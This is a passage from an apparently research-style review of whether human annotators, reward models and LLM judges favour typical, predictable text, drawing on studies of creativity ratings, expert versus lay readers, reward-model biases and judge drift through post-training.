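The researchers favor the explanation that experts misjudge ideas outside their existing knowledge, but they acknowledge that very novel research may have a lower expected payoff. The evaluators were scoring impact, so they could have admired the novelty and still doubted that the project would succeed.

### Forecasting the success of circus acts

Circus acts allow a better test because audience reactions can show whether the evaluators were right. In *Balancing on the Creative High-Wire*, Berg (2016) asked 339 circus professionals to predict how the public would react to videos of new acts. They were 177 creators, 120 managers and 42 people who did both jobs, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Who's the Better Judge of a Good Idea*. Each watched 10 videos and predicted what percentage of the public would like each act, share it and go to see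 it. Another 150 people from outside the industry made the same predictions.

Berg compared the forecasts with the reactions of 13,248 members of the public, who each watched one video. They rated their enjoyment, could share the video, and could give the performers part of a small cash bonus.

Creators predicted the success of other people's acts more accurately than managers did, but they overestimated their own. INSEAD Knowledge's *Forecasting the Success of Innovations* reports that managers did no better than the laypeople overall and did worse on one measure. Lee (2016), describing the research for Stanford's business school, writes that managers tended to undervalue novel acts, including some that became the audience's favorites. The low forecasts for those favorites were mistakes, whereas low scores for novel research proposals may have been correct.

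Most of the managers had once been creators, so a lack of experience doesn't explain their errors. But people who become managers may differ from those who keep performing. Berg therefore ran a laboratory experiment that assigned the roles at random. Some participants first came up with new product ideas, as creators do, while others listed criteria for judging such ideas, as managers do. Everyone then ranked four products. The one that was most successful with consumers was also highly novel.

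Participants in the creator role put that product first more often. borisgloger's *Who Recognizes the Truly Good Ideas?*, a post on a consultancy's blog, gives the rates as 77% for creators and 51% for managers. Guessing would give 25%, so managers still recognized the best idea fairly often. The experiment used only four products, and the best one was also highly novel, so it can't show whether thinking like a creator improves judgment generally or just makes people favor novelty. If it just makes them favor novelty, it would also lead them to choose novel ideas that fail.

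Annotators resemble the managers in this experiment because they typically apply written criteria to responses they did not produce. If the result carries over, asking annotators to write a joke before comparing two others would make them more open to the unusual one.

### Three reasons for choosing the safer response

An annotator might reject an original response because they dislike uncertainty, doubt that the response is useful, or fail to recognize what is original about it. The experiments with lotteries, essays and films weakly support the first reason. The preference for self-driving cars over ordinary ones fits the second, since people seem to welcome new things when there is some evidence that they work. Berg's experiment best fits the third, in that people may notice that an idea is unusual but not see how it could succeed.

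These reasons lead to different predictions about how common pressures affect annotators. The predictions in the table are conjecture, since none of the studies above involved annotation.

| Reason | Annotators must justify choices | Developers check agreement | Disagreement can cost annotators work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dislike of uncertainty | More typical choices if they don't know which reasons reviewers will accept | More typical choices, even on pairs that nobody checks | A stronger shift in the same direction |
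| Doubt about usefulness | Fewer good original responses rejected if writing reasons makes annotators test them | No change in what they believe | More careful testing where a test is possible |
| Failure to recognize originality | Little change, or more typical choices if they argue from fixed criteria | No change, because they already prefer the typical response | No change |

The prediction about unchecked pairs is the most useful for telling the reasons apart. In the lottery experiment, uncertainty about money affected attitudes to something unrelated. If annotators react similarly, worry about losing work should make their choices more conventional throughout a session, including on unchecked pairs. An annotator who only wants to pass the checks has no reason to change their choices on those pairs.

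### How agreement checks could favor typical responses

Annotators could also choose typical responses they don't prefer, just to agree with their colleagues. Suppose an annotator prefers the joke about cold brew's gap year but expects 60% of colleagues to pick the one about mugged coffee. If a developer compares each choice with a random colleague's, the annotator can expect a 60% chance of a match by picking the mugging joke and 40% by picking the favorite. An annotator who could lose work for disagreeing has a good reason to pick the mugging joke.

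If a quarter of the people who prefer the gap-year joke switch for this reason, a 60 to 40 split in favor of the mugging joke becomes 70 to 30. Training amplifies the change. If the starting model produces the two jokes equally often and the KL coefficient is 0.1, the optimal model would produce the mugging joke about 4,800 times as often as the gap-year joke. With the 60 to 40 split, it would produce it 58 times as often.

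The pressure to agree could create a typicality bias even if nobody prefers text for being typical. Annotators might be evenly split between the two jokes but all expect their colleagues to prefer the more familiar one. Those who want to match their colleagues would then choose it, and a regression on their choices would give a positive α. How often this happens depends on how developers check agreement and what annotators know about it.

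Developers can also strengthen a majority preference by how they combine annotators' choices, even if no annotator's judgment changes. Suppose three people judge each pair independently, and each has a 60% chance of picking the more typical response. Taking the majority vote raises that response's share of wins to 65%. Keeping only unanimous pairs raises it to 77%, because the odds of 0.6 to 0.4 become 0.6³ to 0.4³. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, cubing the odds triples the reward difference. This triples any difference in quality as well as any bonus for typicality, so it affects the optimal model in the same way as dividing the KL coefficient by three.

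A rule that keeps only unanimous pairs could also remove many of the most original responses from the data. *The fate of novel ideas* (2024), by Wayne Johnson and Devon Proudfoot, reports five studies in which people disagreed more about the value of novel ideas than of conventional ones. The studies included 523 audience evaluations of films at the Sundance festival and ratings of the 250 most novel and 250 least novel pitches from the television program *Shark Tank*. People also took mixed reviews of an idea as a bad sign and became less supportive of it. However, Boudreau and colleagues found that scores varied no more for novel research proposals than for less novel ones, so the pattern may not hold everywhere.

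If it holds for jokes and stories, pairs that include an original response will split annotators evenly more often. Three annotators all agree on 25% of pairs when opinion is evenly divided, compared with 52% when it is divided 80 to 20. A developer who keeps only unanimous pairs would discard three-quarters of the evenly divided pairs but about half of those divided 80 to 20.

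## Whether expert and lay readers reward different writing

Zhang and colleagues describe a preference for typical text that people generally share. But most annotators have no training in judging jokes or stories, and trained readers may have different tastes. If so, the typicality weight, α, would depend on which annotators developers hire.

Studies of creative writing suggest that training affects which texts readers choose, but it is less clear whether trained readers choose a text because it is less typical.

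### Expert and novice ratings of creativity

Psychologists who compare experts with lay people often use the consensual assessment technique, which Teresa Amabile introduced in 1982. Researchers ask people to make something, such as a collage or a poem, and experts in the field then rate how creative each work is. The experts work alone, without a checklist or definition of creativity, and rate the works relative to one another. Researchers treat the average rating as the best available measure of a work's creativity. The technique relies on the experts' judgment, so it can't show whether that judgment is right, but it can show whether other people agree with it.

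Kaufman, Baer and colleagues (2008) gave 205 college students ten minutes to write a haiku-like poem about science fiction. Ten published poets and 106 other students then rated the poems (*A Comparison of Expert and Nonexpert Raters Using the Consensual Assessment Technique*). Kaufman, Baer and Cole (2009) did the same with very short stories, using ten fiction writers and teachers as the experts (*Expertise, Domains, and the Consensual Assessment Technique*).

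| | Poems | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between experts' and students' average ratings | 0.22 | 0.71 |
| Reliability of ten experts' average | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Reliability of ten students' average | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| Reliability of 106 students' average | 0.94 | 0.93 |

Reliability here means how closely a group's average rating would match that of another group of the same size and kind, with 1 as a perfect match. Individual students hardly agreed with each other. The figures imply a correlation of about 0.1 between two students' ratings, compared with about 0.3 between two poets and 0.55 between two fiction experts.

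The average of 106 students was still very stable, because averaging cancels out individual tastes and leaves what the students have in common. For poems, this shared taste was only weakly related to the poets' taste. Correcting for the remaining random error raises the correlation between the groups only to about 0.25, so the students' inconsistency doesn't explain the disagreement. For stories, the corrected correlation is about 0.77.

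Kaufman and colleagues suggest that students agreed with experts more about stories than about poems because more people read fiction than poetry. If so, annotators should differ most from experts on kinds of writing they rarely read.

The poets also seemed harsher, with an average rating of 3.09 against the students' 4.47, but this comparison is unreliable because the paper describes a scale from 1 to 6 and reports student averages as high as 6.88.

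Partial expertise seems to bring people's ratings closer to those of experts. In one of Amabile's early studies, artists' ratings of children's collages correlated at 0.65 with art teachers' ratings and 0.44 with psychologists'. In their review *Beyond New and Appropriate*, Kaufman and Baer (2012) conclude that novices may be poor judges of creativity, while people with some relevant experience may be a workable compromise.

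These ratings don't directly measure a preference for typical text. The researchers asked how creative each work was, and a student might call a poem uncreative and still like it best. The researchers also didn't measure how predictable the poems and stories were.

### Choosing between human and AI prose

In a more recent experiment, readers chose the better of two texts, which is closer to what annotators do. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, recruited 28 writers, nearly all from graduate creative writing programs in the United States. The writers imitated 50 well-known authors in excerpts of up to 450 words. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro did the same task and instructions were identical, including 20 samples of each author's work and a summary of what the new excerpt should contain.

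Readers then compared a human excerpt with an AI excerpt on the same content, without knowing who or what wrote either one. The 28 writers were the expert readers, but they never judged their own work. The lay readers were 516 college-educated people recruited through Prolific, a site for paid study participants. Readers chose the better-written excerpt or, in separate comparisons, the one closer in style to the author's original passage.

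| Models | Readers | Odds ratio for quality | AI chosen for quality | Odds ratio for style | AI chosen for style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted | Experts | 0.13 | 27% | 0.16 | 29% |
| Prompted | General readers | 1.82 | 57% | 1.06 | 51% |
| Fine-tuned | Experts | 1.87 | 58% | 8.16 | 74% |
| Fine-tuned | General readers | 5.42 | 70% | 16.65 | 80% |

An odds ratio above 1 favors the AI excerpts. The ratios make the preferences look stronger than they were, because the study divides the odds that readers chose the AI excerpt by the odds that they chose the human one. If readers choose the AI excerpt with probability p, the result is

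odds ratio = [p / (1 − p)]²

The table's percentages for the prompted models come from this formula, which also reproduces the percentages that Chakrabarty and colleagues give for the fine-tuned models. An odds ratio of 0.13 means that experts chose human writing about 73% of the time, a preference of less than three to one rather than the almost eight to one that the ratio seems to imply.

With prompted models, the two groups still disagreed, with experts clearly preferring the human excerpts and general readers modestly preferring the AI excerpts. Similarly, 54% of more than 86,000 readers preferred AI passages to human ones in a March 2026 New York Times quiz cited by Chakrabarty and colleagues. *The Reader is the Metric* (Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno, 2025) reports that a 2024 study by Porter and Machery found that ordinary readers often preferred AI poems even to those of canonical poets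 such as Shakespeare.

General readers also agreed with each other much less than experts did. Chakrabarty and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa (κ), which is 0 when agreement matches chance and 1 when it is perfect. For the quality of prompted excerpts, κ was 0.41 among experts and 0.08 among general readers. Given how often each group chose the AI excerpt, two experts would agree on about 77% of pairs of excerpts and two general readers on about 55%.

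### Training the models on authors' books

The experts' preference reversed when the AI text came from fine-tuned models. Chakrabarty and colleagues fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. Each copy wrote one excerpt, which readers compared with three human imitations of the same author. Experts preferred the AI excerpts, narrowly for quality and strongly for style. General readers preferred them by a wider margin.

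The experts had therefore objected to something about the way the prompted models wrote, not to AI text as such. Fine-tuning on the books removed or outweighed whatever they disliked. The test used only 30 AI excerpts, though, and the researchers had GPT-4o correct grammar and inconsistencies in them, which may have helped the excerpts win.

*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, January 2026) reports an experiment with 131 general readers. Three experts and five general readers compared the human and AI excerpts in each pair, and each group's choice was decided by majority vote. With prompted models, the experts chose the human excerpt in 82.7% of pairs and the general readers in 44.0%. After fine-tuning, the experts chose the AI excerpt in 62.2% of pairs and the general readers in 68.9%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

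The two papers agree partly because they used the same 28 experts, so the second is not an independent replication. Its summary reports that lay judges consistently preferred AI writing, but they chose it in 56% of 150 pairs, which could easily be chance. The larger group of 516 readers gives better evidence of a small preference. That group's results also show that the gap between experts and general readers narrowed after fine-tuning but didn't disappear.

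### The qualities that readers mentioned

Readers had to explain their choices. According to Chakrabarty and Dhillon, general readers often wrote that an excerpt flowed well, was better organized or was easier to follow. One complained that the sentences were unbearably long in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, an author famous for long sentences. Experts wrote more about the narrator's point of view, the imagery and whether details revealed character. They also objected to passages that explained what the scene had already made clear.

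The general readers' explanations fit a preference for text that is easy to process. But the instructions may have encouraged such explanations, since the listed criteria were coherence, "natural and smooth writing", and how well the excerpt achieved its goals. Experts saw the same instructions and still preferred the human excerpts to those from models that were only prompted, so the wording can't explain the whole difference between the groups. It could explain part of the general readers' preference for AI text. Developers who give annotators similar criteria may be unintentionally asking for smoothness.

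Marco and colleagues looked for such differences without relying on readers' explanations. They combined five existing datasets, with 1,471 stories and 101 readers, and measured 17 features of each story. For every reader, they trained a model to predict from these features which of two stories the reader had rated higher. They then grouped the readers by the features that mattered most in the predictions.

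The readers fell into two groups. For the first, mostly lay readers, the important features included sentence complexity, varied vocabulary and readability. The AI texts that many of these readers preferred had long, elaborate sentences but relatively few long words. For the second group, mostly critics and professional writers, the variety of themes, sentence rhythm, rhetorical devices and shifts in mood mattered more.

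The grouping may partly reflect what the readers were reading. No dataset had experts and lay readers judge the same stories, and the human competition differed greatly. The four datasets for which the paper gives preference rates show the problem:

| Readers | Human texts | AI texts | Readers favored AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business students | Film synopses from public databases | A small fine-tuned model | 58% |
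| Creative writing students | Five stories from one comic prompt | 12 models of varying ability | 23% |
| Literary critics | Synopses by the novelist Patricio Pron | GPT-4 | 13% |
| Professional writers and other literary experts | Stories from The New Yorker | GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 | 2% |

Lay readers might also have preferred The New Yorker's stories. The features that predict a reader's choices also depend on the texts being compared. Pron's synopses had much more varied moods than GPT-4's, so anyone who preferred Pron for any reason would appear to care about mood. The experiment by Chakrabarty and colleagues is better evidence that readers differ, because both groups compared the same excerpts.

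The business students rated the AI synopses higher on most qualities, such as readability and attractiveness, but rated the human ones slightly higher for creativity. Even without an expert comparison, this suggests that lay readers can notice originality and still prefer a less original text overall.

### Whether experts reward originality

Professional authors' work differs from AI text in many ways besides originality, and experts may respond to those differences. The reader studies are still often taken as evidence that experts value originality and lay readers don't. That is plausible, since professional writing tends to be less derivative. Marco and colleagues cite an index by Lu and colleagues that measures how little of a text could be pieced together from existing web pages. Professional authors scored 66% higher on it than language models.

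The best evidence that experts penalize overused language comes from clichés. Chakrabarty and colleagues had a language model list the clichés in each excerpt, and two of the researchers kept only those they both agreed on. They also scored every excerpt with Pangram, a program that detects AI text. Experts were less likely to choose excerpts with higher Pangram scores, and cliché density accounted for about 16% of this link. All three style measures in the analysis together accounted for about 25%. After fine-tuning, the share due to clichés was close to zero.

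The link between detection scores and experts' quality choices mostly restates that experts preferred the human excerpts. Pangram identified 97% of the prompted AI excerpts and never flagged a human one, so its score is almost a label for who wrote the text. The score's estimated effect on experts' choices was −2.01 on the log-odds scale, which is an odds ratio of 0.13, the same as in the main result. The analysis can't show whether experts recognized AI writing and marked it down, or disliked features that AI writing happened to have.

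Experts may also have a typicality bias, toward what is typical of literary fiction. The expert readers and the writers they judged were the same 28 people, most of whom had trained in American graduate writing programs (MFAs). In later interviews with Chakrabarty and Dhillon, one said that students arrive having read the same books, and another compared AI's uniform voice to "the homogenizing impulse of American MFA programs". Shared conventions would help explain why experts agreed with each other so much more than general readers did. A base model's log-likelihood would probably miss this bias, because a restrained literary style is unusual on the internet even if it is standard in writing workshops.

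Fine-tuning raises the same problem. An excerpt that closely imitates a distinctive novelist may be improbable under a base model but very familiar to a reader who knows the novels. Experts who preferred these excerpts for style rewarded their close match to an existing author, as the question required.

Experts may also value difficulty, or they may find difficult prose easier to read than lay readers do. Someone who has read hundreds of long, winding sentences can probably take in another one with little effort. Both groups could then prefer text they find easy to read and still choose different texts. Experts can be drawn to easy prose too. One of the interviewed writers admitted to looking mainly for readability and perhaps choosing the easier excerpt over the more unusual one.

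Effort is a simpler explanation for some of the gap. Experts earned $75 for ten judgments of quality, while general readers earned about $15 an hour. The experts' explanations averaged 126 words and the general readers' 79. With more time and better pay, general readers might have noticed more of the faults experts described. The researchers did exclude anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on a comparison, which should have removed the least careful readers.

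### Whether these studies measured typicality

Of these studies, only the one by Marco and colleagues used log-likelihood, which was about equally important for predicting both groups' choices. This is weak evidence that experts and lay readers care equally about typicality. Importance doesn't show whether readers favored probable or improbable text, so the two groups could have had opposite preferences. The score also adds up log-probabilities over the whole story, which mixes predictability with length, and it comes from a tuned model instead of a base model. The published averages are positive, although a sum of log-probabilities can't be above zero, so it's unclear whether a higher score means more probable text.

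In the experiment with prompted models, the choice of readers could change even the sign of α. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, general readers' 57% preference for the AI excerpts corresponds to a reward difference of about 0.30 in favor of AI, while the experts' choices correspond to about 1.02 in favor of the human excerpts. If the AI excerpts had an average log-likelihood 0.4 nats per token higher, and the excerpts were otherwise equally good, α would be about 0.75 for general readers and about −2.5 for experts.

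Both suppositions could be wrong, and the second probably is, since experts pointed to specific faults in the AI excerpts. The first can be tested because Chakrabarty and colleagues have published the individual judgments. Anyone with the excerpts could score them under a base model and check whether predictability affects expert and lay judgments differently. Comparing excerpts with similar numbers of clichés and similar detection scores would help separate the effect of predictability from that of other marks of AI writing.

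### What a reward model learns from readers who disagree

A reward model can learn a clear preference even when lay readers agree little with one another. It is trained on many annotators' choices across many pairs, so it averages over those choices much as psychologists average over raters. At a κ of 0.08, the average choice of 19 readers would have a reliability of about 0.62, and the average of 100 readers about 0.90. The students who rated poems also agreed little with one another, but their average rating was very stable.

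The reasons readers disagree affect what the reward model learns. If many readers choose carelessly, the overall choices move toward an even split and the learned rewards move closer together. For example, a 60 to 40 preference becomes 55 to 45 if half the readers choose at random. The tuned model would then favor the preferred text less strongly, whatever kind of text it was.

If readers disagree because their tastes differ, averaging their preferences can favor a text that is few people's favorite. Suppose readers compare one plain story with five unusual ones, each the favorite of a different fifth of readers. Readers choose their favorite over the plain story 90% of the time, but choose the plain story over each of the other four unusual stories 65% of the time. Across all readers, the plain story beats each unusual story by 54% to 46%, and any two unusual stories tie.

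A reward model that predicts these choices perfectly gives the plain story the highest reward, by about 0.16. If the starting model wrote all six stories equally often, training to the optimum with a KL coefficient of 0.1 would make it write the plain story half the time. Everyone in this example prefers some unusual story to the plain one, but the plain story gets the highest reward because the only thing they have in common is a mild dislike of the other unusual stories.

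Researchers could partly separate carelessness from differences in taste by showing each reader some pairs twice. Careless readers would often contradict themselves, while readers with strong individual tastes would mostly repeat their choices. The reader studies report how much readers agree with each other, but not how consistent each reader is.

Greater agreement also has a drawback, because it produces larger reward differences. If a model initially used the human and AI styles equally often, training on the general readers' choices with a KL coefficient of 0.1 would make the AI style about 20 times as common as the human style. Training on the experts' choices would make the human style about 27,000 times as common as the AI style. The model trained on the experts' choices might write better prose, but it would almost never use the AI style, which the experts chose 27% of the time.

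## Whether reward models and model judges inherit the preference

Annotators' preferences often influence a language model through a reward model or a model judge. Either one could reproduce annotators' preference for typical text, exaggerate it or lack it. Either could also have a similar preference that didn't come from annotators.

### How a reward model exaggerates a preference

A reward model that has learned a preference exactly can still strengthen it. Suppose 55 of 100 annotators prefer the joke about mugged coffee to the one about the latte in therapy, so the learned rewards differ by 0.2. A developer who uses the reward model to label new pairs usually labels the higher-scoring response the winner. The mugged coffee joke then wins every time instead of 55 times in 100. No finite reward difference gives a 100% win rate under the Bradley-Terry formula, so DPO on these labels keeps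 pushing the two jokes' probabilities apart until training stops.

Reward models can also pick up a preference from very little data. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues removed every response with a list from a set of preference pairs, trained a reward model on the rest, and tested it on 200 pairs of responses that differed only in whether they used a list. The model picked the response with the list 51% of the time. They then added a few pairs in which a response with a list beat one without. When these made up 0.14% of the data, or at most about 100 pairs, the rate rose to 71.5%. At 0.7%, it was 77.5%.

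These few pairs had so much influence because they were the only ones with information about lists, and the list won in all of them. A typicality bias in human data would look different because nearly every pair differs in typicality, and the more typical response wins only slightly more than half the time.

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) studied weaker patterns of this kind in 2,500 pairs of responses from Skywork, a dataset that developers often use to train reward models. When only one response in a pair used jargon, it won 54.4% of the time. When only one had a list-like structure, it won 65.5% of the time.

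They then isolated such features by having GPT-4o rewrite responses to exaggerate length, structure, jargon, flattery of the user or vagueness, and then rewrite the results without the exaggeration. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. On average, people mildly disliked the exaggerated versions (a correlation of −0.12 between the features and their choices), while a reward model trained on Skywork clearly favored them (+0.36).

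Four reward models trained on this dataset disagreed with the majority of people on 39.4% of the pairs. The disagreement rate was above 50% for jargon and vagueness but about 15% for structure, which both people and the models liked.

A likely reason is that useful and useless features occur together in ordinary data. Answers with jargon may win slightly more often because experts use jargon, and a reward model that can't easily detect expertise learns to reward the jargon, even in answers that show no expertise. Typicality could work the same way. If broken responses are usually improbable, a reward model that is poor at detecting contradictions may learn to reward probable text instead. It would then have a typicality bias even if the annotators had none.

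The study supports this mechanism but doesn't show that it applies to typicality, which was not one of the five features. Vague text is probably easy to predict, but jargon probably isn't. Skywork's labels come from both people and models, although the paper treats them as human. The comparison records only which response scored higher, so a tiny advantage counts as much as a large one.

The training data seem to be part of the cause, because changing them changed the reward models. Bharadwaj and colleagues added training pairs in which a good response beat a worse one with an exaggerated feature. The gap between how often reward models and people chose the exaggerated versions fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Disagreement with people fell to 32.5% overall but rose slightly for structure and flattery, which the reward models had not favored more than people did.

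Training a language model against a reward model can further amplify the language model's existing tendencies. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues used their reward models to label responses from Llama 3 8B, which already tended to use lists and bold text, and then trained it on those labels with DPO. Afterward it used both more often, even when the reward model had been trained on data without them. Cleaning the preference data may therefore not be enough to prevent this amplification.

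### Judges and text they find familiar

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024) provided early evidence on model judges in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*. They asked eight models to choose between answers that people had compared on Chatbot Arena. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its answer to a rival's, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the rival's.

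To find out why, they measured each answer's perplexity, or how unpredictable it was to the judge. Four of the six open models they could measure favored low-perplexity answers more strongly than people did. These judges treated equally predictable answers about the same whether or not they had written them, which suggests that a judge's apparent preference for its own writing is partly a preference for familiar writing. But the researchers couldn't obtain perplexities from GPT-4, the model with the largest self-preference, and most of the six were small 2023 models that judged poorly.

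Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, tested the idea on somewhat newer models from four families: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. Each family judged every pairing of the four families' answers to 194 prompts, in both orders. A strong family wins often whoever judges it, so the researchers compared different judges' support for the same family's answers. Judges supported their own family's answers 6.7 percentage points more than other judges did.

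Human judgments of quality don't explain the judge's preference for answers from its own model family. Among 248 pairs on which two human annotators agreed, controlling for their verdict barely changed the family effect. Familiarity may explain more of it. Answers from the judge's own family had an average log-likelihood of −0.69 per token under the judge, compared with −1.38 for other answers, and controlling for likelihood reduced the family effect by 61%. Awuni and colleagues don't treat 61% as the share caused by familiarity, since something else could make an answer more predictable and also lead the judge to prefer it.

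The effect of likelihood was modest. With model judges, a lead of one standard deviation in likelihood would shift an even comparison to about 54 to 46, compared with about 59 to 41 for human raters on the matched HelpSteer pairs. This doesn't show that judges favor typical text less than people do, because the judges reversed their verdict in 55.4% of pairs when the order changed, and the study counted those pairs as ties, which shrinks every other effect. The two studies also measured likelihood differently, one under the judge and the other under a separate base model.

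*The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) compared how a model judge, Llama 3.3 70B, and 115 people rated creative writing. Both rated 100 stories from a Reddit forum and 100 stories by five recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, without knowing who or what had written them. They scored the stories from 1 to 5 on 11 qualities.

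| Quality | People: human stories | People: AI stories | Judge: human stories | Judge: AI stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |
| Originality | 3.13 | 3.18 | 4.68 | 5.00 |
| Novelty | 3.03 | 3.18 | 4.20 | 4.90 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |

In the table, all the differences in the judge's ratings are statistically significant, but none of those in people's ratings are. The judge also tended to score less predictable stories lower on all 11 qualities, even originality and novelty. People showed the same tendency, but weakly. The strongest correlation between their ratings and perplexity was −0.23, for how well a story achieved its aims.

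Much of the judge's apparent preference for predictable text could come from the difference between human and AI stories. Among the AI stories alone, the judge gave very slightly higher scores to those with higher perplexity. This comparison is more relevant to most preference data, where all the candidates come from models. The judge gave every AI story a 5 for originality, so its scores could not rank them on that quality.

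The human ratings are also a rough standard. Each story had only about two raters, and 91% of the raters were native Italian speakers. They could read the stories in Italian, and Gemini's translations of the human-written ones may have smoothed out amateur prose and made the two groups of stories more alike.

Images provide a cleaner test because one of the two doesn't match the prompt. In an example from *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics*, the prompt asks for an animal near a pond with exactly one small branch. The correct image shows a cockroach, and the other shows a cat but gets the branch wrong. Automatic metrics, reward models and model judges often scored the more prototypical image higher, while people followed the prompt more closely. Automated evaluators can therefore favor typical images where people mostly don't, although matching a picture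 to a description is a different task from choosing a joke.

### Following judges through training

The studies of judges so far tested finished models, so they can't show whether the judges' preferences came from post-training. Nik Khah and Bahreini tested this directly by following two open families of 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, from the base model through SFT and DPO. OLMo-2 also had a final stage of reinforcement learning.

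Each of the seven models wrote 20 very short stories for each of ten prompts. The other family's base model then measured how surprising the stories were per token.

As judges, the models each compared 200 pairs of stories by the other family. The stories in a pair came from different stages of training. Base models can't reliably follow instructions, so the researchers placed both stories in a text that ended just before the name of the "better" or "more creative" one. They then read off the probabilities the model gave to "A" and "B" as the next token, averaged over both orders, and fitted

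p = a + b · (difference in surprise) + c · (difference in log length)

where p is the probability of picking a given story and the differences are that story's values minus its rival's. A negative b means that the judge favors predictable stories of the same length.

Before looking at these slopes, the researchers checked whether each judge preferred a story to the same words in random order. The table gives the main results, with the lean defined as −b in percentage points. A positive lean means the judge favored the more predictable story.

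| Model | Surprise of its stories, compared with base | Lean when asked for the "better" story, per nat | Picked the intact story as "better" | Picked the intact story as "more creative" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 base | – | 5.7 | 100% | 95% |
| OLMo-2 SFT | −9.2% | 4.8 | 97% | 47% |
| OLMo-2 DPO | −7.0% | 6.4 | 98% | 47% |
| OLMo-2 final | −7.7% | 6.9 | 98% | 48% |
| Zephyr base | – | −2.4 | 97% | 88% |
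| Zephyr SFT | −24.9% | −2.3 | 88% | 13% |
| Zephyr DPO | −24.0% | −7.6 | 98% | 40% |

Both model families' writing became more predictable, almost entirely during SFT. As judges, the models hardly shifted toward predictable stories. For an average pair of stories, which differed by 0.40 nats per token, the OLMo-2 judges' lean toward the more predictable story grew from about 2.3 percentage points in the base model to 2.8 in the final one. Zephyr's judges leaned slightly toward the less predictable story, and more so after DPO. Only the lean of OLMo-2's base model was clearly different from zero.

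The study used ten prompts, so it could have missed a larger change. Nik Khah and Bahreini calculated that post-training could have increased a judge's lean toward predictable stories by up to 2.7 points on an average pair and about 5 points on the pairs with the widest gaps. For comparison, the α of 0.57 from HelpSteer implies that human raters lean by about 11 points on a pair with a similarly wide gap of 0.82 nats.

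An increase of 5 points would still matter if a developer trained a model on the judge's preferences. A 55 to 45 split becomes about 88 to 12 in the optimal model if the starting model produces the two responses equally often and the KL coefficient is 0.1. The study's estimates are all below one point, which would give at most 60 to 40. The evidence favors a small effect but does not rule out one large enough to narrow a model's outputs.

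Even the direction of the judges' preference is uncertain. Stories from later stages are more predictable, but they may also be better or worse in other ways. When the researchers adjusted for stage, using only longer stories, the preference of OLMo-2's later judges reversed. They therefore claim only that they did not detect the expected increase.

Post-training had a much clearer effect when the question was about creativity. Both base models nearly always chose the intact story over the scrambled one, but every post-trained model failed this check. Zephyr's SFT model chose the scrambled story as more creative 87% of the time, and most of the others tended to answer "A" whichever story came first. Using the models' usual chat format didn't help, but asking which story was "better" instead of "more creative" did.

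Nik Khah and Bahreini suspect that Zephyr's SFT model treats "creative" as meaning "unusual", even if the text makes no sense. The trained models gave varied answers on real stories, so the failure doesn't prove that their judgments of those stories are worthless. But a developer who tried to counter typicality by having such a judge pick the more creative response might reward nonsense.

Training also made the judges more sensitive to irrelevant features. When asked about creativity, they favored longer stories more than their base models did, and by the end of training their answers depended more on the order of the stories. The study covers only two families of small models, and larger judges may handle the word "creative" better.

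### The same model as judge and as reward model

The judge-drift study also compared how probable each story was under a family's finished model and under its base model, which bears on reward. For all ten prompts in both families, the stories' probability under the finished model, relative to the base model, increased from base to SFT to DPO stories. From OLMo-2's base stories to its DPO stories, the difference in log probability rose by 1.0 nat per token.

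This quantity is close to the log-probability ratio that DPO treats as reward, but it has the opposite sign, is averaged per token, and is measured from the base model instead of the SFT model. Interpreted as a reward, it is clearly higher in finished OLMo-2 for later stories from the model's own family. Yet the model barely favors predictable stories when prompted to choose the better story.

Part of the shift occurs because models assign high probability to their own samples. But neither the finished OLMo-2 model nor its base model wrote the SFT and DPO stories, and the finished model still assigned higher probability to the DPO stories. A model's judgments are therefore a poor guide to the preferences that training has built into its probabilities.

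### Responses of similar quality

A typicality bias should matter most when responses are about equally good, and automated scores also agree less with people in these cases. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 responses to open-ended requests, and 25 preferences for each of 500 pairs. They compared these with scores from six reward models and four model judges, and with perplexities from 56 language models. All three kinds of score tracked people's average ratings less well when responses were similar in quality or when people disagreed about them.

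Some of this drop is unavoidable. If a score correlates at 0.6 with human ratings overall, it will correlate at only about 0.35 in a subset where the ratings vary half as much, even if it is just as accurate there. Disagreement among raters also lowers the correlation, because an average of 25 widely scattered ratings is less precise. The results show that reward models are unreliable for close calls, but not that they are especially bad at judging them.

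The results also don't test whether people use typicality as a tiebreaker. The researchers used people's ratings to select responses of similar quality. If people had rated typical responses higher for being typical, this selection would have removed some of the differences that a test needs. The results do imply that something other than people's average opinion often decides between responses of similar quality. It could be length, jargon or familiarity to the reward model, and any of these would influence training in the same direction each time.

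*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, the September 2026 re-examination, disputes three other claims by Jiang and colleagues:

- **Two clusters.** They reported that models' metaphors about time fall into two main groups, rivers and weavers. In data they shared from 43 models, 90.2% of responses mentioned a river and only 3.3% weaving, so there was one dominant metaphor and many rare ones.
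- **The size of the effect.** They treated a similarity score above 0.8 as a sign of convergence. But 20% to 32% of pairs that answered the same prompt with different ideas also scored above 0.8. The original pairs did so two to three times as often, so some excess similarity remains.
- **The remedy.** They concluded that a general solution requires changes to training. In the re-examination, rewording the prompt raised measured diversity, although the number of distinct ideas did not clearly increase.

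None of these objections concerns the comparison with human ratings. That comparison remains undisputed, but the re-examination didn't check it either.

### How the findings fit together

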